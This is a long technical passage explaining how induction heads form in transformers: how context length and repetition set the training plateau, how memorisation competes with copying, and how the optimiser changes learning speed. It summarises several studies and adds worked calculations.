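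While the output matrix was frozen, the matching and previous-token matrices learned nothing. The output matrix could learn the correct pairs on its own, although accuracy remained poor. The matching matrix learned more easily with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix did with the matching matrix frozen. Training all the matrices together seemed to help, possibly because progress in one gives the others a stronger signal.

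An experiment also tested the readout step with realistic amounts of data. A handful of batches of 8,192 characters each was enough to start recovering the correct output pairs from evenly spread attention, and longer vectors made this easier. This supports the readout step better than the theorem does, because the experiment used the real alphabet and finite data.

When all the weights were trained and the network included layer normalisation and a nonlinear MLP, recall rose much as it did in the simplified network. With four heads in each layer, one first-layer head handled most of the attention to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the matching.

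### Weak previous-token attention late in the sequence

The factor $1/i$ in the previous-token score implies that later positions learn more slowly. The first trigger is also less likely to occur at these positions, since a common character usually appears early, and this should slow their learning further. In the freezing experiments, the network learned the links for the first 64 positions much faster than the rest.

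Wang and Sato found that this weakness persisted. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 tokens, and it failed to learn most of the previous-token links beyond position 128. They then replaced absolute positions with relative ones, so that a single vector means "one place back" wherever the token is. Every position then contributes to the same link, and their version of the three-step proof shows that the link's strength doesn't depend on position. In their experiment, the network with relative positions learned more than 90% of the intended links.

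Accuracy changed only modestly when models trained on 128-token sequences were tested on 256-token ones, falling from 83% to 79% with absolute positions and rising from 87% to 90% with relative ones. Missing late links may matter little because the second head can usually copy from an earlier occurrence of the trigger. With relative positions, the network links "one place back" to each token separately, so previous-token attention fails for tokens that never appeared in training.

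### Why global bigrams come first

When Bietti and colleagues trained the feed-forward layer together with the attention matrices, the network learned the global bigrams well before the induction head. The feed-forward layer receives the current character directly, which is all it needs to predict the second character of an ordinary pair. Attention at first blends the whole sequence, so one extra copy of the answer is hard to detect. Recall in the output matrix also rose early, but copying improved only slightly until recall rose in the other two matrices.

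Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, made the two kinds of prediction compete at the same position. They used one fixed trigger, followed half the time by its usual output for that sequence and half the time by a generic token that was the same in all sequences. The network learned to predict the generic token within very few steps and later learned to copy the output. When they removed the second layer's MLP from the trained network, the network gave the correct output a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had stored the generic token, while the induction head attended only to the outputs.

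Their analysis of the first gradient step, in a simplified one-layer model, explains the difference in speed. The feed-forward layer can detect the generic token from a number of sequences that grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The attention layer needs a number of sequences at least proportional to the vocabulary size, because it must find the same signal in an average over many tokens. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token, attending to the correct output reduces the loss more than attending to the generic token.

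Chen and colleagues saw a similar order in Pythia-1B, a language model with public training snapshots. They gave it sentences such as one where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model predicted "the" as the next word, and after about step 2,000 it preferred "Mary". This task uses several kinds of attention head, so the result is an analogy rather than a direct test of induction heads.

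### How triggers and outputs change the speed

Bietti and colleagues found three changes to the data that slowed the formation of the induction head. They looked at recall in each matrix to see where the delay arose.

| Change to the data | Matrix that seemed to cause the delay | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers per sequence | Output | The data contain fewer output tokens to learn from |
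| Rare fixed triggers | Output | The data contain fewer output tokens to learn from |
| Random triggers instead of fixed ones | Matching and previous-token | The matching matrix has to store more triggers |

All three reasons are conjectures. The recall curves fit them, but the comparison for random triggers isn't quite fair, because with fixed triggers, recall in the matching matrix covers only those few characters, which is an easier test. The "rare" triggers were the sixth to tenth most common characters, so they were only moderately rare.

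In the table, the number of triggers per sequence and the size of the pool they are drawn from have opposite effects. More triggers in a sequence provide more outputs to copy, which helps the output matrix learn. A larger pool slows learning in the matching matrix because each character is a trigger less often. With five triggers per sequence drawn evenly from 65 characters, any given character is a trigger in only one sequence out of 13.

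*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) derived this second effect for a one-layer transformer that is given each token's predecessor, with one trigger per sequence. After one gradient step, the strength of each matching pair was inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. This supports the conjecture about random triggers, at least for the start of training. In the paper's experiments, a larger pool of possible triggers also made it harder for the model to learn an induction head instead of a shortcut based on trigger spacing.

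How much rarity matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, trained two-layer transformers on 24-token sequences with triggers or outputs of unequal frequency, then tested them with equal frequencies. They compared the standard AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately, with Muon, which rescales a whole matrix update so that its weaker directions count about as much as its stronger ones. The two performed similarly when training frequencies were equal, but as the skew increased, AdamW's accuracy fell sharply while Muon's held up well.

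Their theory for a single associative memory suggests why. A plain gradient step stores each pair with a strength proportional to its frequency, so common pairs make rare ones hard to retrieve. If the frequency of the item of rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{a}$ with $a>1$, one plain step can store roughly $d^{1/(2a)}$ items in a $d\times d$ matrix, and one Muon step roughly $d^{\,1+1/(2a)}$. For $d=128$ and $a=1.5$, these formulas give about 5 and 645 items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap narrows with more steps, so the formulas describe early training better than the final result.

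The choice of training outputs affected how well copying generalised. Bietti and colleagues trained some networks with uniformly random outputs and others with outputs drawn from the global bigrams, so that each trigger's output was a character that often follows it in Shakespeare. Networks trained on uniform outputs copied well when tested on either kind, but those trained on bigram outputs were less accurate on uniform ones. The researchers suggest that uniform outputs provide more varied training examples, and that the feed-forward layer already predicts many bigram outputs, which leaves little error for the induction head to correct. Consistent with this, training on bigram outputs reduced recall in the output and matching matrices but hardly affected the previous-token matrix.

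Natural text has many more relationships between tokens than this task. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) extends the early-gradient approach to such text. Its formulas build the weight matrices from three kinds of relationship: which tokens directly follow each other, which are interchangeable, and which tend to appear before others at a greater distance. The weights of a transformer trained on natural language closely matched these formulas, even beyond the early stage of training.

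## How context length and repetition set the length of the plateau

In the three-step proof by Bietti and colleagues, gradient descent trains one matrix at a time, so the proof can't predict how long the plateau lasts when the whole circuit is trained at once. Two analyses from 2025 do predict the plateau's length. Muşat and colleagues follow all three strengths of an induction head and find that training time grows with the square of the context length. *The emergence of sparse attention* isolates a single attention step, finds that its training time grows only in proportion to context length, and calculates how much repetition shortens that time.

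### A task with nothing to memorise

In the task that Muşat and colleagues use, each sequence has $N$ item-label pairs and then a query that repeats one of the items. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the network has to copy the label from the context. The loss is the squared distance between the network's output vector and the correct label.

The position vectors are random too. Each item gets a new one, and its label gets the same vector with the two halves swapped. The network therefore can't learn to attend to, say, the sixth position, but it can learn how a label's position vector relates to its item's. This relation takes the place of "one position back", and $p$ measures how strongly the first layer uses it.

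The network has two attention-only layers with one head each. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream as extra coordinates instead of adding it, so tokens, notes and copied vectors never mix. Each layer has one matrix in place of the usual query and key matrices, and a final matrix produces the output. If items have $d$ coordinates, the network has $28d^2$ weights, or 28,672 at $d=32$.

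### Why training stays in 19 directions

The proof that training uses only 19 directions relies on symmetry. Suppose we apply the same rotation or reflection $E$ to all the item and label vectors. The new data are exactly as likely as the old, so the average gradient stays the same. But passing the new data through the network turns any block $G$ of the gradient that links item or label vectors to each other into $E^\top G E$. Therefore $G = E^\top G E$ for every $E$.

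Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this. If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, the off-diagonal entries in that row and column change sign, so they must be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, the two corresponding diagonal entries swap, so they must be equal. A single number therefore describes a block of $d^2$ weights.

Blocks that link items to positions are zero, because flipping the sign of all the position vectors turns $G$ into $-G$. Blocks that link positions to positions keep two numbers, one for identical position vectors and one for vectors with swapped halves. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output matrix. Weights that start at zero fit this pattern, and every gradient step preserves it.

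The symmetry is exact only if each step uses the full data distribution. Any finite batch breaks it slightly, but the final weights still had the predicted structure in runs with ordinary batches. The theorem doesn't determine which of the 19 numbers grow, so the timing analysis relies on the experiments to identify them and fixes all but $p$, $m$ and $r$ at zero.

### Readout in time N, the rest in time N squared

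The timing analysis also assumes that all the vectors have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, that no token attends to itself, and that the query always matches the last pair. The loss then depends only on the three strengths and $N$:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1-\frac{2rs}{s+2N-1}+\frac{r^2(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2},\qquad s=e^{ma},\qquad a=\frac{e^p}{e^p+2N-2}.$$

As in the nested-logit formula, $a$ is the share of the correct label's note that comes from its item. The query gives that label a share $s/(s+2N-1)$ of its attention. As long as attention is nearly even and $N$ is large, gradient descent changes the three strengths at these rates:

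$$\frac{dr}{dt}\approx\frac{1-r}{N},\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}\approx\frac{r\,e^p}{2N^2},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}\approx m\,\frac{dm}{dt}.$$

- **Readout.** Evenly spread attention returns the average of $2N$ vectors, one of which is the correct label. The push on $r$ is therefore of order $1/N$.
- **Matching.** The first layer also averages evenly, so the item makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of the correct label's note. Raising $m$ barely raises that label's score, and a higher score barely changes the output, because the label has only about $1/(2N)$ of the attention. Multiplying these two small factors gives a push of order $1/N^2$.
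- **Previous token.** Better notes help only as far as the second layer uses them, so $p$ grows at $m$ times the rate of $m$.

Muşat and colleagues define a strength's emergence time as the time when it first reaches one half. They prove that for large $N$ this time is of order $N$ for $r$ and of order $N^2$ for both $m$ and $p$. The strengths emerge in the order $r$, $m$, $p$.

They describe the last gradient, the one on $p$, as very strong once the other two strengths are in place. Their equations give it the same order as the gradient on $m$, though, and the delays can be estimated by solving the approximate rates with $r$ at 1. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Dividing the third rate by the second gives $p=m^2/2$, so $p$ is only one eighth when $m$ reaches one half. Substituting this into the second rate gives

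$$t\approx 2N^2\int_0^{m}e^{-u^2/2}\,du .$$

Matching emerges after about $0.96N^2$ units of training time, and previous-token attention emerges after about $1.7N^2$. The strengths rise sharply at about $\sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2$, or $2.5N^2$.

The strengths therefore reach the threshold of one half well before the circuit is useful. With $N=16$, $r=1$, $m=1$ and $p=0.5$, all three strengths count as having emerged, yet the query puts only 3.3% of its attention on the correct label, compared with 3.1% if attention were even. The loss is 0.966, compared with 1 at the start and 0.969 once the readout was in place. The theorem is about this early point on the plateau, but the sudden drop in loss also comes after a time of order $N^2$, so the square law should hold for it as well.

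### Where the extra factor of N comes from

If the previous-token step already works, each label's note contains only its item and $a$ is close to 1. The rate for $m$ is then approximately $r\,e^m/N$, so the circuit takes a time of order $N$ to form. Nguyen and Reddy found this linear law for a one-layer network whose tokens already combine an item with its label.

When an induction head forms from scratch, its training signal passes through two averages, one in each layer, and each weakens the signal by a factor of about $N$, the number of pairs in the context. With 100 pairs, having two averages instead of one makes the plateau about 100 times as long. The extra delay arises because the first layer has to learn to join the tokens in each pair, so a model whose second layer received complete pairs might not have this delay.

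To check the theorem, Muşat and colleagues trained the three strengths at a range of context lengths, and the emergence times approached the predicted quadratic curve. They still started the strengths at zero, used perpendicular vectors and placed the matching pair at the end, but they lowered the threshold for $m$ and $p$ to 0.1 to separate the two more clearly. The theorem was proved for large $N$, and the check shows that it already works at moderate $N$. Whether the same law holds for a network with all its weights free remains untested by this check.

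The plateau's length depends somewhat on the position of the matching pair. Labels near the start of a sequence have few tokens to average over, so their notes contain more of their own item. If the matching pair could be anywhere in the sequence, a rough calculation (also not in the paper) gives an initial push on $m$ of order $(\ln N)/N^2$, so the plateau's length would grow slightly more slowly than $N^2$.

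Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness makes the circuit form sooner by bringing items of the same class closer together, which shortens the *effective* context. They expect that some position embeddings could have a similar effect, but they tested neither idea. If the effective context were $N/B$ pairs, the circuit would emerge $B^2$ times as fast, but this probably overstates the speedup. Repeats give the query more correct labels to find, but they also add the item to the information stored at other tokens, so correct labels don't stand out much more than before. In a 2026 follow-up, Muşat and colleagues proved that the push on the circuit is proportional to $B$ when other items dominate the context.

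### One attention step on its own

*The emergence of sparse attention* starts with a simpler problem, in which each sequence has $T$ random vectors with $d$ coordinates and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix $W^*$. The model learns one attention score per position and a matrix $W$, which it applies to the weighted average of the vectors. To solve the problem, it has to attend to the last vector and match $W$ to $W^*$. The scores depend only on position, so the model does not match tokens by content.

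Two numbers describe its progress. The score gap $g$ is how much higher the relevant token scores than the others, and the readout strength $r$ here measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$. Near the start,

$$\frac{dr}{dt}\approx\frac{1+g}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

As in an induction head, the readout moves first, and each then speeds up the other. Solving these equations gives the time at which the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$:

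$$t_\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right).$$

The factor $T$ appears because the relevant token starts with only $1/T$ of the attention. The factor $\sqrt d$ reflects the size of $W^*$, because a single example gives less information about $W^*$ when it has more directions.

In simulations of the model, the loss took approximately $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$ units of time to fall by 80%, which is almost exactly the predicted dependence on $T$ and $d$. The absolute times agree less well. For $T=512$ and $d=64$, the predicted formula gives about 18,000 units, while the fit to the simulations gives about 5,600. The formula overshoots because it treats the growth of attention as linear, when a softmax makes it exponential. Replacing $1+g$ with $e^g$ and $r$ with $re^g$ in the two rates gives the same integral as before, but a time of about $1.25\sqrt d\,T$,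 or 5,100 units. (This correction is not in the paper.) The corrected time has no logarithm, so it also fits the measured exponents better.

### Repetition within a sequence and across sequences

The authors' slides for *The emergence of sparse attention* use *Harry Potter* to illustrate two kinds of repetition. Harry's name comes up many times within one chapter, which is in-context repetition, or burstiness. It also appears more often than Sirius Black's across all the books, which is cross-sample repetition. Zipfian data have a great deal of cross-sample repetition.

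In the minimal model, in-context repetition means the relevant vector occupies $B$ positions instead of one. It then starts with a fraction $B/T$ of the attention, so the plateau length depends on $T/B$ rather than $T$. Doubling the number of copies therefore has the same effect as halving the sequence length. In the simulations, plateau length fell as $B^{-0.99}$.

For cross-sample repetition, the team chose one special vector and made it the relevant token in a fraction $\rho$ of sequences. The predicted plateau length is then proportional to

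$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{\rho^2 d+(1-\rho)^2}} .$$

The denominator is the speed-up, and it is larger when the vectors have more coordinates.

| Share of sequences with the special vector ($\rho$) | Speed-up at $d=64$ | Speed-up at $d=256$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |

The model learns how $W^*$ acts on the special vector well before it learns the rest of $W^*$. This is enough for attending to the relevant position to reduce the loss, and better attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors. The plateau is therefore shorter, even on test sequences without the special vector. But the other directions of $W^*$ appear in fewer sequences, so the model takes longer to learn them accurately, and varied data eventually give a lower loss.

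Frequent items help attention itself to form in this mechanism. This differs from the account of how Zipfian data affects the competition between memorising and copying, in which frequent items helped the network memorise and rare items pushed it towards copying. The two effects can coexist, but the minimal model has only one fixed mapping to learn, so it can't show which would dominate when memorising competes with copying.

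### What changes in a real transformer

The team then trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token could be anywhere and an extra coordinate marked it. The loss again dropped suddenly, after roughly $0.76\,d^{1.29}(T/B)^{0.80}$ steps. Longer sequences still delayed the drop and in-context repetition still brought it forward, but the exponents differed from those in the earlier task. Cross-sample repetition also made the drop come sooner, although no power law fit its effect well.

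Much of the change comes from the optimiser, since the transformer was trained with Adam and the theory assumes plain gradient descent. In a one-layer, one-head transformer, plateau length grew as $T^{1.07}$ with stochastic gradient descent and as $T^{0.57}$ with Adam, which was almost a hundred times faster on the hardest settings. The task also affects the exponent, which fell to about 0.3 with Adam when the relevant token was in a fixed position. The linear and quadratic laws therefore describe gradient descent on particular tasks, and the exponent can be considerably different in other training setups.

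### Associative recall

The closest test of an induction head in *The emergence of sparse attention* is associative recall. Each sequence lists $N$ pairs of tokens, such as "Z Y", and ends with the first token of one pair, for which the model has to give the second. The pairings change with every sequence. The team trained four-layer transformers with Adam and measured the number of steps to 5% accuracy. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the full fit behind the two exponents given earlier was

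$$0.55\,V^{0.79}\,N^{2.25}.$$

For 256 tokens, this comes to about 22,500 steps with 16 pairs and 107,000 with 32 pairs. The third layer learned to attend to the preceding token and the fourth to select the answer. Both patterns formed at about the same time, in a single jump.

The team suggests that the exponent on $N$ is so high because the model must learn two attention patterns together, and each adds to the exponent. They did not derive this, but the square law of Muşat and colleagues is a worked example, in which each layer contributes one factor of $N$.

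The similarity between 2.25 and 2 is weaker support than it looks. Adam lowered the exponent for a single attention step to between 0.3 and 0.8, so two steps might be expected to give at most about 1.6. Something else seems to lengthen the plateau in associative recall, and neither analysis identifies it. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that a linear law holds for a complete induction head on this kind of task.

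Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also found that longer sequences make learning more abrupt. Their transformers predicted rows of cells in which each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. As the rows grew longer, the loss curve changed from a smooth decline to a plateau followed by a sudden drop. With 512 cells per row, the model learned immediately when the researchers biased its attention towards the correct cells. They kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so longer rows also meant fewer examples per step, which may account for some of the delay.

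How a network must combine the tokens it attends to can affect the difficulty of learning as much as how few there are. In a second task from the same study, each output depended on whether a fixed subset of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The models could learn this for very small and very large subsets, but with 32 bits in all they failed on medium-sized ones, so sparser attention was not always harder to learn.

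In all these tasks, a longer context mainly adds distractors. In ordinary text, the effect of context length can reverse because a longer passage also contains more repeats to copy. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form earlier in language models with longer contexts.

### The cost of too much repetition

The associative-recall experiments also varied both kinds of repetition. With in-context repetition, the query's pair appeared 1, 2, 4 or 8 times on average. With cross-sample repetition, one of two chosen tokens was the query in up to 80% of sequences. On test sequences with no repetition, recall emerged up to about four times as fast with in-context repetition and about twice as fast with cross-sample repetition.

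The fourfold figure may partly reflect how the team generated the data. They inserted the query's pair at each of the $N$ places independently, with probability $B/N$. If they also did this at $B=1$, about 36% of those sequences would have lacked the pair, so the model could not have solved them by copying. At $B=8$, almost every sequence would have contained the pair.

More repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but too much made the models worse on sequences without repeats. When the query's pair appears several times and every other pair only once, a model can answer correctly by naming the most common second token in the sequence, without matching anything. With 32 pairs and $B=8$, only about one training sequence in a thousand contains the query's pair exactly once, so the loss hardly penalises this shortcut. Those few sequences still had an effect, since test accuracy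 began to rise again late in training in some heavily repetitive runs.

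## How rare tokens, changing pairings and bursts scale the learning signal

In the 2025 task that Muşat and colleagues analysed, every sequence used new items and labels, so the network had nothing to memorise. In a July 2026 follow-up, they added pairs that stay the same throughout training, so memorisation could compete with copying. They proved how the learning signal for an induction head depends on how many tokens are new, how often familiar pairs change, and how often a pair repeats.

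### Three settings for the data

Each sequence contains $N$ pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the network has to give the second. A common token has a fixed vector and a usual partner. A rare token gets a new random vector in every sequence, so the network can't memorise anything about it. Three numbers describe the data:

- **Rare share ($f_r$).** The probability that a token, including the query, is rare.
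- **Changing pairings ($f_v$).** The chance that a common token's partner in a sequence differs from its usual one. In computer science books "Turing" often follows "Alan", but elsewhere the next word may be "Baker".
- **Burstiness ($B$).** The average number of times the query's pair appears in the context.

The context always shows the correct partner for that sequence, so copying can answer every query. Memory can answer a query only when it is common and has its usual partner. The team calls $f_v$ within-class variability, but it is more like changing a class's label between sequences than varying the drawings of one character. The Omniglot experiment that gave each class several possible labels, but only one within any sequence, also favoured copying.

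### Why 28 directions are enough

The network has two attention-only layers with one head each, and uses 128-dimensional vectors. It learns one matrix of attention scores per layer and one output matrix, about 49,000 weights in total. The team proved that if these weights start within a certain 28-dimensional set, gradient descent keeps them there.

The proof uses symmetry, as the 2025 proof of 19 directions did, but the data are now less symmetric. Suppose a and b are usual partners, and so are c and d. If all common pairs are equally frequent, swapping a with c and b with d in every sequence gives equally likely data. The average gradient therefore has the same effect on both pairs. Any matrix built from it links tokens with only three strengths: one between every token and itself, one between every token and its usual partner, and one between all unrelated tokens. The third drops out if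 the token vectors sum to zero.

A matrix can therefore do two things with tokens: link each one to itself or to its partner. It can also do two things with positions, linking each one to itself or to the other position in its pair. Random offsets between pairs make all other positional links useless. The total follows by counting:

| Part of the network | Possible links | What they can read | Directions |
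|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 4 | Original content only | 4 |
| Second attention layer | 4 | Original content or first-layer note, for query and key separately | 16 |
| Output matrix | 2 (tokens only) | Original content, or what either or both layers passed on | 8 |

By the theorem, the average gradient at any point in this set points along the set. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the set, apart from noise due to finite batches. Ordinary random weights start outside it. The team observed them moving towards it in training but did not prove that they will.

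Only four of the 28 strengths grew appreciably. Three were the previous-token strength $p$, the matching strength $m$ and the readout strength $r$. The fourth, written $u$ here, links the query directly to its usual partner by adding $u$ to that partner's logit.

### How memory weakens the push towards copying

Let $\theta$ stand for $p$, $m$ or $r$, and let $z_k$ be the logit of token $k$. For the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent pushes $\theta$ at the rate

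$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}=\sum_k\left([k\text{ is correct}]-\hat P(k)\right)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\hat P(k)$ is the predicted probability of $k$. Memory adds a fixed amount to one logit, which leaves $\partial z_k/\partial\theta$ unchanged. It can therefore affect copying only through the predicted probabilities. While copying is still weak, the push is roughly proportional to the probability that the correct token lacks, $1-\hat P(\text{correct})$.

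There are three kinds of query:

| Query | Share of the data | Effect of a complete memory | Push that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | $f_r$ | None | All |
| Common, usual partner | $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ | Gives the answer | Almost none |
| Common, different partner | $(1-f_r)f_v$ | Favours a wrong token | Almost all |

The third row may look odd, since a confident wrong answer could be expected to strengthen the push. But in a large vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the correct one starts with a probability of only about $1/V$. It already lacks nearly all the probability it could lack, so a wrong guess makes little difference. Adding the first and third rows gives the suppression factor:

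$$\text{push with memory}\approx\left[f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\right]\times\text{push without memory}.$$

If 5% of queries are rare and 10% of common tokens have changed partners, the factor is $0.05+0.95\times0.10=0.145$, so copying keeps 14.5% of its learning signal. If that factor applied to all three strengths from the start, plain gradient descent would take about 6.9 times as long to build the induction head. Adam could shorten the delay because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which partly cancels a uniform reduction.

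With $f_r=f_v=0$, the factor reaches zero only in the limit of perfect memorisation. In a vocabulary of 80 tokens, a memory with $u=5$ gives the correct token a probability about 0.35 below 1, and $u=10$ reduces that gap to 0.004.

The limit is also too pessimistic when partners change. If 10% of common tokens have a different partner, the loss is lowest when memory gives the usual partner a probability of 90%, because greater confidence costs more on the exceptions than it gains elsewhere. The second row of the table then keeps a tenth of its push, which adds $0.95\times0.90\times0.10$, or 8.6 percentage points. The total comes to about 23% instead of 14.5%. (This correction is not in the paper.)

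### A delay or a deadline

The factor plays the same role as $c_1$, the error left by memorisation in Nguyen and Reddy's theory. Their pairs were all fixed, so $c_1$ could fall towards zero, and the model had to learn copying before the signal became too weak. When the data include rare tokens or changing partners, the signal stays above a nonzero minimum, so memorisation delays copying but doesn't prevent it.

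Without such a floor, the outcome depends on how quickly the last errors disappear. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024) worked out this rate in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* for a single matrix that stores pairs of perpendicular vectors. The correct answer's margin over the others grows only with the logarithm of training time, and the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to time.

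If memory here behaves the same way, the remaining learning signal for copying also shrinks in inverse proportion to time. Copying then receives as much total signal between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. This inference is not in either paper. The total keeps growing, so an induction head could in principle still form, but it might take far longer than any practical training run. Nguyen and Reddy's MLP memorised faster than this, and its total effective training time for copying did level off.

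### Why bursts multiply the push

Burstiness instead strengthens the learning signal for the induction head. This signal is the sum of contributions from the pairs in the context. The proof shows that an unrelated pair contributes zero on average, because it provides no consistent evidence about the answer. Each copy of the query's pair contributes the same amount, so $B$ copies make the signal $B$ times as strong as one copy would.

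This holds only if irrelevant pairs far outnumber relevant ones, because the copies share the query's attention. Suppose that the query gives $B$ correct labels a score of $s$ and every other token zero. Their combined share of attention is

$$S=\frac{Be^s}{Be^s+2N+1-B},\qquad \frac{dS}{ds}=S(1-S).$$

At $s=0$, four copies among 100 pairs make the slope 3.94 times as steep as one copy does. With only eight pairs in the context, four copies make it 3.25 times as steep. The theorem's error term, which is of order $B/N$ relative to the main effect, accounts for this reduction.

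The proof also omits the fact that, early in training, repeats add the query's item to the notes at unrelated pairs too. A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that the result still holds. On average, an extra copy adds as much to the notes at correct labels as to those elsewhere, so each of the $B$ correct labels keeps the lead it would have had without the other copies.

If the learning signal for all three strengths is $B$ times as large, the plateau should be $1/B$ as long. The experiments in *The emergence of sparse attention* roughly match this prediction, although each repeat helped the transformer trained with Adam somewhat less.

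Burstiness and memory act independently in the theorems, so the two factors multiply:

$$\text{push}\approx B\left[f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\right]\times\text{push at }B=1\text{ without memory}.$$

In the example where 14.5% of the signal remains, about seven copies of the pair in a long context would restore the signal to its original strength. Repeating the pair does not help if the bracketed term is zero.

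### Training runs with eight pairs to memorise

The team trained the two-layer network on a vocabulary of 64 rare tokens and 16 common tokens, which formed eight pairs. Each context had four pairs, each appearing once ($B=1$). 90% of tokens were rare, and partners never changed. Training took 250 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent with one random seed.

The memorised-pairing strength $u$ levelled off well before $p$, $m$ and $r$ had changed much, even though only about one query in ten was common. As with global bigrams, the direct link needs no attention pattern. The predicted suppression factor is 0.9 with $f_r=0.9$ and $f_v=0$, so this run shows the order of learning but hardly tests how much memory slows copying.

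To find out what each strength did, the team kept only chosen directions in the trained weights. The copying test used only rare tokens, and the memory test used common tokens with the correct pair missing from the context.

| Directions kept | Copying accuracy | Memory accuracy | Training loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 77% | 22% | 1.41 |
| $p$, $m$, $r$ and $u$ | 76% | 14% | 1.06 |
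| $p$, $m$ and $r$ | 75% | 10% | 1.03 |
| $u$ alone | 1% | 99% | 4.34 |
| Any two of $p$, $m$ and $r$ | 0–5% | 0–6% | 3.99–7.47 |

Copying needs all three strengths of the induction head and almost nothing else. Removing the other directions lowered the loss. The memory column is harder to interpret, because the complete network scored only 22% although $u$ alone scored 99%. A likely reason is that a wrongly copied answer overrides the memorised one, as in Nguyen and Reddy's memory test.

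Directions that can be deleted after training might still have mattered while the circuit formed, so in another run the team reset all but the four strengths to zero after every training step. Copying and memorisation developed much as they had in the unrestricted network. The team interprets the four strengths as a "winning ticket", meaning a small part of a network that learns as well alone as the whole network does. This run is stronger evidence than the deletions, but it used the same simplified design and very small vocabulary.

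Harder tasks need more directions. The team also trained five-layer networks to follow two links in a row, from A to B and then from B to C. In one network, the four strengths that the textbook circuit requires gave 59% accuracy. Adding three more raised accuracy to 92%, close to the complete network's 94%. In a second network, adding one strength raised accuracy from 72% to 84%.

### Three possible induction heads in one network

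In a two-layer network with one head per layer, an induction head can form in only one place. A third layer allows three possible circuits, because any earlier layer can record each position's previous token and any later layer can match against that record. The team trained three-layer networks only on rare tokens, so memorization didn't help and all three circuits could solve the task. They trained only the seven strengths that make up these circuits.

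Five of the seven started at zero. The other two were the matching strengths for the second layer reading from the first and the third layer reading from the second. The team drew each of these two at random between 0 and 0.6, trained several thousand networks, and tested the three circuits separately in each network to identify the winner.

| Layers of the winning circuit | Initial matching strengths that favoured it |
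|---|---|
| Second and third | Large between second and third |
| First and third | Larger between first and second, although this circuit doesn't use that strength |
| First and second | Large for both pairs of layers |

The rule that the circuit whose parts start largest wins holds for the second-and-third-layer circuit but fails for the others. The team's explanation is that the two circuits starting in the first layer share a previous-token head, so progress in one helps the other. This would explain why a strong match in the second layer can benefit a circuit that matches in the third. The second-layer match makes first-layer notes useful sooner, which gives $p$ an earlier push.

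The circuit in the second and third layers competes with both of the others because it uses the second layer to record which token came before each position. If it starts strongly but does not win, it may hold back matching in the third layer and leave the circuit in the first and second layers ahead. The team interprets the learning curves this way but does not claim to have proved it. The boundaries between winners were sharp where circuits compete and blurred between the two that cooperate.

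All these runs used the same data statistics, so the statistics could not determine where the circuit formed. Standard networks have many heads per layer, so many more pairs of heads could form the circuit. The experiment can't show what determines which pair does so in such a network, because training was restricted to the seven selected directions.

### Fixed value maps and perpendicular vectors

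The theorem fixes each attention head's value map, which determines what information the head passes on from the tokens it attends to. Each head copies vectors intact into coordinates that no other head uses, so later layers can always recover them. An ordinary network must learn or repair its value maps while it learns $p$, $m$ and $r$, which could add a delay that the theory leaves out. The team sketches an extension to learned value maps but does not prove it.

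Keeping every head's output separate also requires very wide vectors, because the required width multiplies by one plus the number of heads at each layer. The width was 128 for the two-layer network, 256 for three layers and 1,024 for five. For 12 layers with 12 heads each, it would be more than 20 trillion times the width of the input vectors. The theorem can therefore apply to a full-size model only approximately, if outputs that share coordinates interfere little.

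In the associative-memory view of Bietti and colleagues, long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, but trained embeddings need not be. In the analysis by Cabannes and colleagues, two tokens with similar vectors interfere with each other's stored pairs. If one token is much more common and the learning rate is large, its early updates can erase the pair stored for the other and cause a spike in the loss. When a matrix has too few dimensions for its pairs, this competition can eventually erase most of them. Incomplete memories would leave more for the copying mechanism to learn from, but similar vectors would also cause the induction head to make false matches.

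Even in the small network, the assumptions can't all hold exactly, because the proof requires the common tokens' vectors to be perpendicular and to sum to zero, which is possible only if they are all zero. Subtracting the average from 16 perpendicular vectors of equal length leaves each pair with a cosine of $-1/15$, or about $-0.07$. This error is small and shrinks as the vocabulary grows, so 28 directions should still be a good approximation.

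### Rare tokens that come back

In the theorem, rare tokens never return with the same vector, so their contribution to the signal never fades. Rare words do recur in real text, and a model may eventually memorise what follows them. In that case, $f_r$ is better understood as the share of queries that the model hasn't memorised yet, which shrinks during training.

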